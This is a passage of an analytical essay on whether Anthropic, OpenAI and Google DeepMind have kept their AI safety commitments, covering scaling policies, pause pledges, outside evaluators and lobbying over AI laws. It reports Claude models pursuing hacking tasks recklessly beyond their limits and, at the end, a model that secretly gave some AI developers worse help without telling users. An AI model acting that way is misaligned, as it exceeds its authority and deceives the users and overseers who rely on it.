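Rutter's criticism is stronger than the usual charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic's main justification for building AI, the race to the top, does little to answer it. A careful lab can make its models less likely to help terrorists or escape control, but not less likely to replace junior accountants, and a more reliable model will probably replace more of them. Anthropic can still say that the jobs would go anyway, or that the benefits of AI are worth the disruption, but so could any other AI company, however careful or careless.

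### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported. But people who bought the shares did so in the hope of a profit, and a company with public shareholders has to explain every costly decision to people who can sell at once. Many employees also own shares, so a choice to slow down may now reduce their wealth.

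The company has also grown from a small group of researchers to more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Growth might have caused this even without a listing.

There is little evidence so far that shareholders have made Anthropic less careful. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced a delay in training the company's next model. The harder test will come if a delay lets a competitor take Anthropic's customers, or if the share price falls for so long that employees start to leave.

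OpenAI is also preparing a listing, so it faces similar pressure, and its conduct shows the same tension. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development. Two days later the company told reporters it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

### Has Anthropic begun to slow down?

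Favaro and Clark wrote in June that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic was waiting for the others to act, but since September Amodei has tried much more openly to persuade them.

In his September essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed embedded evaluators, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

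In his November essay, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to build the next one. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with the June paper, which said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. He may have meant only an indefinite halt, but he did not say so.

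Anthropic also decided on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called the delay very substantial in such a close race.

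The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, was less impressed by Anthropic's six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's model, though the group thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models.

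Other measures would do more, according to the same modelling. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The group itself wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations with China, because it thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

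The delay is better evidence of sincerity than of safety. Six weeks could lose Anthropic its place in a race where a few months separate the leaders, although continuing research also reduces that risk. The delay also brought some good publicity soon after a coalition of critics declared that Anthropic was not a safe company. Zarkesh, who doubts that Anthropic has been good for the world, still gave it "a great deal of credit" for the delay, the embedded evaluators, and the transfer of many researchers from capabilities to safety.

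Zarkesh worries more about whether Anthropic is willing to trust its rivals. The company justifies staying ahead by saying that others are less responsible, so it has a reason to think badly of them. In November OpenAI published closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, as a possible basis for common limits on AI progress. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch" but feared that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against almost any shared measure. On 4 December Anthropic published its own figures and offered to collaborate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

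## Have the labs kept their safety promises?

Any agreement among the labs to slow down would depend on each keeping its word when that becomes expensive. All three have published safety commitments since 2023, so there is now a record to check. Anthropic's record is the most detailed and the most disputed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards at each higher level and were loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone.

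Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind its models. At the British government's AI summit that autumn, it said that if a model had certain dangerous capabilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until safeguards were in place.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In a footnote on how to classify models, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

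Anthropic always said that it would revise the policy as it learned more, and it had done so eight times by July 2026. These are some of the main changes recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
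| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main route to these risks |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause | A company that paused alone could leave the world less safe |
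| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the definition of automated AI research | The threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Two of the changes came shortly before the old rules would have applied. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It had dropped the ASL-4 promise less than two months earlier and relaxed the rule on insiders eight days earlier. Its reasons are plausible, but changing a requirement so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion. Anthropic broke the ASL-4 promise, which was specific and had a clear deadline, though the breach was minor. It did write some thresholds beyond ASL-3, but it conceded in 2026 that its higher levels were still "largely undefined".

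A more important change attracted less notice. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the second version widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then have to press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not include the wider exception among the most notable changes in its changelog. In May 2025, it still opened its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

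### What version 3 put in its place

Anthropic announced version 3 on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but none of its published reasons concerned the Pentagon. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 protections already in place, but the stronger security needed to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

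Version 3 also added two kinds of public document. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models and explaining why it believes the benefits justify that danger. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs. In the most likely situation, a close contest with at least one careless competitor, Anthropic has promised only to analyse the risk and explain its decision.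 In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that AI could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. In July Anthropic specified that steady progress does not count as acceleration, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because a steady trend may continue. But under this definition AI could be doing much of the research without triggering either promise to delay.

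### Was it a broken promise?

In defending the change, Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and that rivals had adopted similar frameworks. But the thresholds proved hard to apply. Claude now passes most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that newer models arrive before the results. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it hoped and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a finding by RAND, a policy research institute, that protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

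One executive gave TIME a simpler explanation, which Semafor quoted: it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also quoted a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But that comparison supports binding commitments, because Ulysses had himself tied to the mast while he could still think clearly, so that he could not give in to the Sirens later.

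Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought the old rule would have tempted a company to deny that a model had reached a threshold or to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit it was unlikely to pause than to retain a promise it would not honour. But they criticised Anthropic for letting people believe that the pledge was binding, and said that it would now be "grading its own homework". They added that if the problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

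Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, has described the old pledge as an "implied" commitment. That word is too weak, because Anthropic wrote in the 2023 text, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" the measures for containing it.

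It is fairest to say that Anthropic broke its promise, though it has a partial defence. It withdrew the promise publicly and gave reasons. By its own account, it had not yet faced the situation in which it would have to pause while others raced ahead. It had also reserved the right to revise the policy, but that right makes most sense for tests and safeguards, which should improve as knowledge does. If it also covers removing the central commitment, the commitment was never binding. Competition was not a surprise either, since Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and had already refused to treat their recklessness as an excuse.

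Anthropic's later promises are smaller but easier to check. In November Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he gave no test for deciding that. Outsiders with enough access could verify the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that this offer was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme danger, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

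### A separate framework for the law

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. Anthropic wrote a new document for this, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than use its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept as a voluntary statement of best practice. The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

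In its announcement, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" when competition intensifies. Little more than two months later, it publicly abandoned the commitment to pause. California had no obvious power to enforce that pledge because it was part of the voluntary policy.

A reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that a company that risks a fine for missing any published goal will publish only goals it is sure to meet. The drawback is that the more ambitious document becomes easier to change. Anthropic had never promised to make its voluntary policy legally binding, so this is a change of policy rather than a broken promise.

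### OpenAI's promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned that month. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it.

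That August, Altman said OpenAI remained committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this as the original promise, but that promise was for research on controlling superintelligence, while safety efforts across a company can include filtering a chatbot's answers. His rewording made it harder to see that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI could say that the four-year deadline, in July 2027, has not passed, but the team it made the promise to no longer exists.

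OpenAI handled its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, more openly. Under the first version, from December 2023, it would not release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk remained "critical". In April 2025 it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

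OpenAI announced this policy change. Anthropic had written its own exception for competitors six months earlier. In February 2025, Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of some safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. By the spring of 2025, all three labs' policies allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival was careless, so none of them could still count on another's policy as a firm limit.

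OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 9 October 2026 is harder to judge. According to the Associated Press, the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

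Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. Whether the company broke that assurance depends on what the researchers disclosed and whether they had permission, and neither side has published enough to settle the question. A company may fairly dismiss people for leaking trade secrets, but if OpenAI punished the researchers for speaking candidly to an evaluator, its promises about outside scrutiny are much less credible. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them.

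### Google DeepMind's late reports

Google has made fewer dramatic promises, and its main failing has been publishing safety information late. In July 2023, it and other companies promised the White House to publish reports, including safety test results, on all significant new public models. In Seoul in May 2024, it and another group of companies promised to be open about how they manage severe risks.

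On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and within days offered it to all users of its chatbot. It did not publish a safety report until 16 April, and that first report was only about six pages long. Google said this was because the release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

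Calling a model "experimental" is a weak excuse when anyone could use it, since the label doesn't prevent misuse. Google kept its promise late and at first poorly. It later published fuller information, and in November 2025 it issued a separate report on severe risks with Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

### What the scorecards measure

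Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In December OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C, while Anthropic stayed at a C+. In both editions, no company earned better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The institute's grades are more informative because it wants to halt the AI race and so has no reason to flatter Anthropic.

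*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the pledges they had made to President Biden. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, so they may underrate companies that disclose little and overrate those that disclose a lot.

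Both scorecards are older than version 3 of Anthropic's policy. They suggest that the three labs generally do better than the rest of the industry, though the best overall grade is only a C+.

### Nathan Calvin's nine objections

On 19 October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, complained that Anthropic's response to criticism of its leaked draft bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on X two days later and that more than 800,000 people had viewed his reply by the time of the article. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt the company. The table gives Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's answers, with a verdict on each.

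| Calvin's objection | Amodei's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips | Ordinary business | Ordinary business |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Ordinary business | Ordinary business |
| Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | Ordinary business, but in tension with its warnings |
| Heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research | Ordinary business | Ordinary business, but in tension with its warnings |
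| Version 3 of the scaling policy | Necessary flexibility | Broken promise, openly announced |
| The separate compliance framework | Necessary flexibility | Changed policy |
| A misleading letter to Congress about hacking by Claude | Could have been handled better | Error, and a serious one |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place", after a White House accord on AI | Could have been handled better | Error of tact |
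| The draft bill overriding parts of state law | Could have been handled better | Error, by Amodei's account |

Amodei also pointed out that the first four items were older than his September call to slow down. That matters less for the third and fourth, because he now wants the law to restrain the use of AI to speed up AI research, and what Anthropic does after September matters more than when it started. However, Anthropic had never promised not to do this, and its own staff had published figures on it. The comment about second place was tactless just after companies had agreed to cooperate, but it bluntly restated what Amodei has always said about the race to the top.

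The letter to Congress deserves a harsher verdict than "could have been handled better". Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration, but in a September assessment it concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems they attacked were real. Legislators rely on a company's account of its own accidents because they have few other ways to learn what happened.

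In a letter of 2 September, Representative Greg Casar told Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that the company had not released the logs he had asked for or fully answered most of his questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). One of those questions was how often in the past year a model deployed inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised limits.

### Amodei's counter-list

Amodei answered with nine decisions of his own from the past year, which he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost:

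- support for SB 53 and other state laws
- strict safeguards against biological weapons
- a delay in releasing Mythos
- an essay on AI policy
- the refusal of the Pentagon's terms
- support for export controls on chips
- a ban on sales to companies controlled from China
- detailed safety reports
- a gift of 5 per cent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund

The delay to Mythos is among the best evidence on the list. Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protections against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it let only a small group of partners use them for cyber defence. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which is a real sacrifice in such a close race.

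Other items required less sacrifice or had additional advantages. Publishing an essay is a small sacrifice, the law now requires some of the safety reporting, and export controls deprive Chinese competitors of chips. Mowshowitz accepted that the nine decisions had been a considerable sacrifice for Anthropic, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced it to make several of them.

Together, they are better evidence that Anthropic cares about safety than that it keeps its promises, because a company can make large voluntary sacrifices and still break a particular commitment. The biological safeguards are the exception, because they fulfilled part of Anthropic's original policy. Anthropic built its filters to meet that policy's ASL-3 standard and has kept them even though, by Amodei's account, rivals use their strictness as a selling point against it.

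### Who checks the labs?

Most of these judgements depend on what the labs choose to disclose. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving the access Amodei had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

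The first results of this access appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason for a lab worried about a race, but it could also serve to protect trade secrets. METR was free to disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the removed evidence, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

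Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compared these ties with the rules for accountants, who generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated.

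The evaluators' lack of authority is the more serious weakness. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank, unlike an AI lab, cannot send its supervisors away. METR can expose a broken promise, which is more than outsiders could do before, but it cannot make a lab keep its promises. OpenAI's arrangements have similar limits. Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

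In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how its models are designed.

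The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that misled customers while using a safety pledge to sell to them. Publicly dropping a pledge is not deceptive in itself. OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge and Anthropic's commitment to pause could both raise the question of whether customers were misled, though the FTC has not said that it is examining either. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not prove guilt. The FTC is part of a government that has been fighting Anthropic since February, which is a reason to judge any case it brings by the documents. But it has subpoenaed OpenAI as well, and unlike METR it can compel a company to hand over material it would rather keep private.

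## Are safety warnings a cover for commercial advantage?

Anthropic asks governments to pass laws on AI safety. Some critics think it warns about AI to get laws that would protect it from competition. They call this regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules for its own benefit. Many safety advocates now complain instead that the rules Anthropic asks for are too weak to constrain it.

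### The charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described AI on X as a "real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). A week later Amodei responded by stressing his company's work with the government and calling for a national standard (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025).

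Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker had just repeated hearsay from people he trusted that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks called this "hubristic".

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson wrote that Amodei "isn't really a fan of AI for everybody" and that Anthropic had vocally opposed open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. He thought this opposition was a mistake for three reasons: if all AI were closed, its owners would have unimaginable power; other people have huge incentives to build models anyway; and the best defence against AI will be more AI, so wide access makes everyone safer. He thought Anthropic consistently wanted to be "the one winner with all of the power".

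His first reason is the strongest, and it holds even if Amodei is sincere about the dangers. His third is more plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses, than for biological weapons, where a vaccine takes much longer to make than an outbreak takes to spread.

### How safety rules could shut out rivals

Safety rules can favour large developers over small ones in several ways, most simply through fixed costs. Suppose testing, lawyers and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of it on compliance, but one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

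Licensing can do more damage, because a new company must wait for permission while established ones keep selling. Officials may also rely on the established companies for advice on what a licence should require. Some critics accuse Anthropic of wanting licences. Sam Altman of OpenAI openly proposed a licensing agency for the most powerful models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

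Rules that look neutral can harm open models. A developer who has published a model cannot watch how people use it, block a dangerous user or switch the model off. A law that required any of these would in effect ban open release, and companies that sell closed models would no longer face their cheapest competition. Someone who sincerely feared misuse might want the same law, since users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

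Finally, even a good law may hurt some large companies more than others. A lab that already tests its models thoroughly loses little when the law requires everyone to do so, and it can gain an advantage over a careless competitor that has to spend money and time catching up.

### What Anthropic supported in California

Two California bills and the federal draft that leaked in October 2026 show what Anthropic has actually asked for.

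| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Leaked federal draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation above which it applied | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Financial test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Revenue test of $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety plans, outside audits, the ability to shut a model down | Published safety plans, incident reports | Published safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluation |
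| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation for a first violation | $1 million per violation | Left blank |
| Anthropic's position | Hedged approval after amendments | Endorsement | Its own proposal |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Under revision |

OpenAI and Andreessen's investment firm opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for changes, chiefly that the state generally not penalise a company before any harm had occurred. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted much of what it asked for. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

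This is weak evidence for Sacks's theory. A company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would be unlikely to ask for less of it, and most startups would have been exempt because they never spend $100 million training a model. Startups that build products on Claude are also Anthropic's customers. However, Anthropic also did not act like a company that wanted the strictest possible rules.

Anthropic was less hesitant about SB 53 than it had been about the earlier bill, SB 1047. Amodei told the public broadcaster KQED that SB 1047's precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date. He liked that SB 53 distinguished between large and small companies, because he did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

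Large labs could comply with SB 53 cheaply. The law mostly required them to keep publishing their existing safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A California State Assembly analysis recorded that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

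The same analysis listed Anthropic, labour unions and safety groups among the supporters of SB 53. It listed two industry associations as opposed outright and three others, including CCIA, whose members include Google, as opposed unless the legislature amended the bill. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom that August warning against rules that might drive startups out of California, though he did not name the bill. The biggest companies would not have resisted SB 53 if it had obviously favoured them. Anthropic may still have gained an advantage over labs that had neglected safety, as careful companies do under any law that rewards care.

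The federal government has also been less hostile to open models than Thompson suggests. He blamed Anthropic for helping to bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests. On open models, the order required only a study, and the Commerce Department concluded in 2024 that the government should not restrict them for now.

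### Chips and campaign money

Amodei has campaigned for strict controls on selling advanced chips to China. In January 2026 he said that letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips there was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Controls do help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors. But if his motives were purely commercial, he would probably have kept quiet, because Nvidia supplies Anthropic and had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in it.

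Thompson also criticises this policy, but for bad judgement. He argues that China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs chips from TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. If China cannot have advanced AI and AI is as powerful as Amodei says, he argues, destroying TSMC would become a rational way to ensure that nobody has it.

Anthropic's opponents started spending on elections earlier and with more money. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light national rules in place of state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers included Andreessen's firm, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, as a state legislator. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20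 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Both sides have a financial interest. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in many AI startups that would rather avoid new duties, so his side's warnings about regulatory capture deserve the same suspicion as Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe. Still, the money shows that some of the people who would gain most from OpenAI's success expect to do better with fewer rules. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety laws are a scheme to protect the leading labs as a group.

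### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was 37 pages long, unfinished, and marked "privileged and confidential". Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, noted that Anthropic's name appears nowhere in it, but the company soon confirmed that it had shared the text with a few congressional offices. These were its main terms, as Rijo and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described them:

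- The Commerce Department would oversee the most powerful models, and outside evaluators would assess them every 180 days. A lab could pay its own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.
- Commerce could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend one.
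- The court could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- States could no longer make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation for these developers. They would keep their laws on matters such as child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

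This last term is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. It would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that both bills would displace much the same state laws, but that Anthropic's would give the public less in return. Anthropic's bill would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

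The rules for suspending a model drew the most anger. Judges would have had to decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell them to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. He concluded that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law.

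The draft also gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules later. This is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, when it endorsed SB 53, that "Regulators should have the ability to update rules as needed". Amodei had also objected to SB 1047 because he expected its tests to become obsolete quickly. Hashim did find the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

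Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's published policy ideas written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He said the danger thresholds came from existing California law, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down its models. He conceded less on suspensions, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts must guard against its abuse.

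Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare, and Hegseth had already tried to cut it off from the whole defence industry. But Anthropic's draft went further than that worry justified. Cimino compared the proposed power to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law a judge can order a dangerous activity to stop before the employer has been notified. Congress could allow similar orders for AI and let the company challenge them immediately afterwards.

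Amodei has since said that he had not read the text and that his team went beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account makes it less likely that he planned this deliberately, but it is a poor excuse, because he says influence over legislation is one of the benefits of staying at the frontier.

The draft is awkward for both Sacks and Anthropic. It would have covered models trained with a tenth of the computation needed to fall under California's law, so it would have reached more developers. But a company trying to exclude rivals would have wanted licences and a powerful regulator, and Anthropic proposed neither. Its draft looks much more like a large company's attempt to protect itself from the government.

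### Did Anthropic sabotage its rivals?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, found a better example of a safety measure that could suppress competition. He accused Anthropic of anticompetitive conduct when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, because the model secretly gave worse help to some AI developers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quoted his complaint that Anthropic was doing this "without telling the user".

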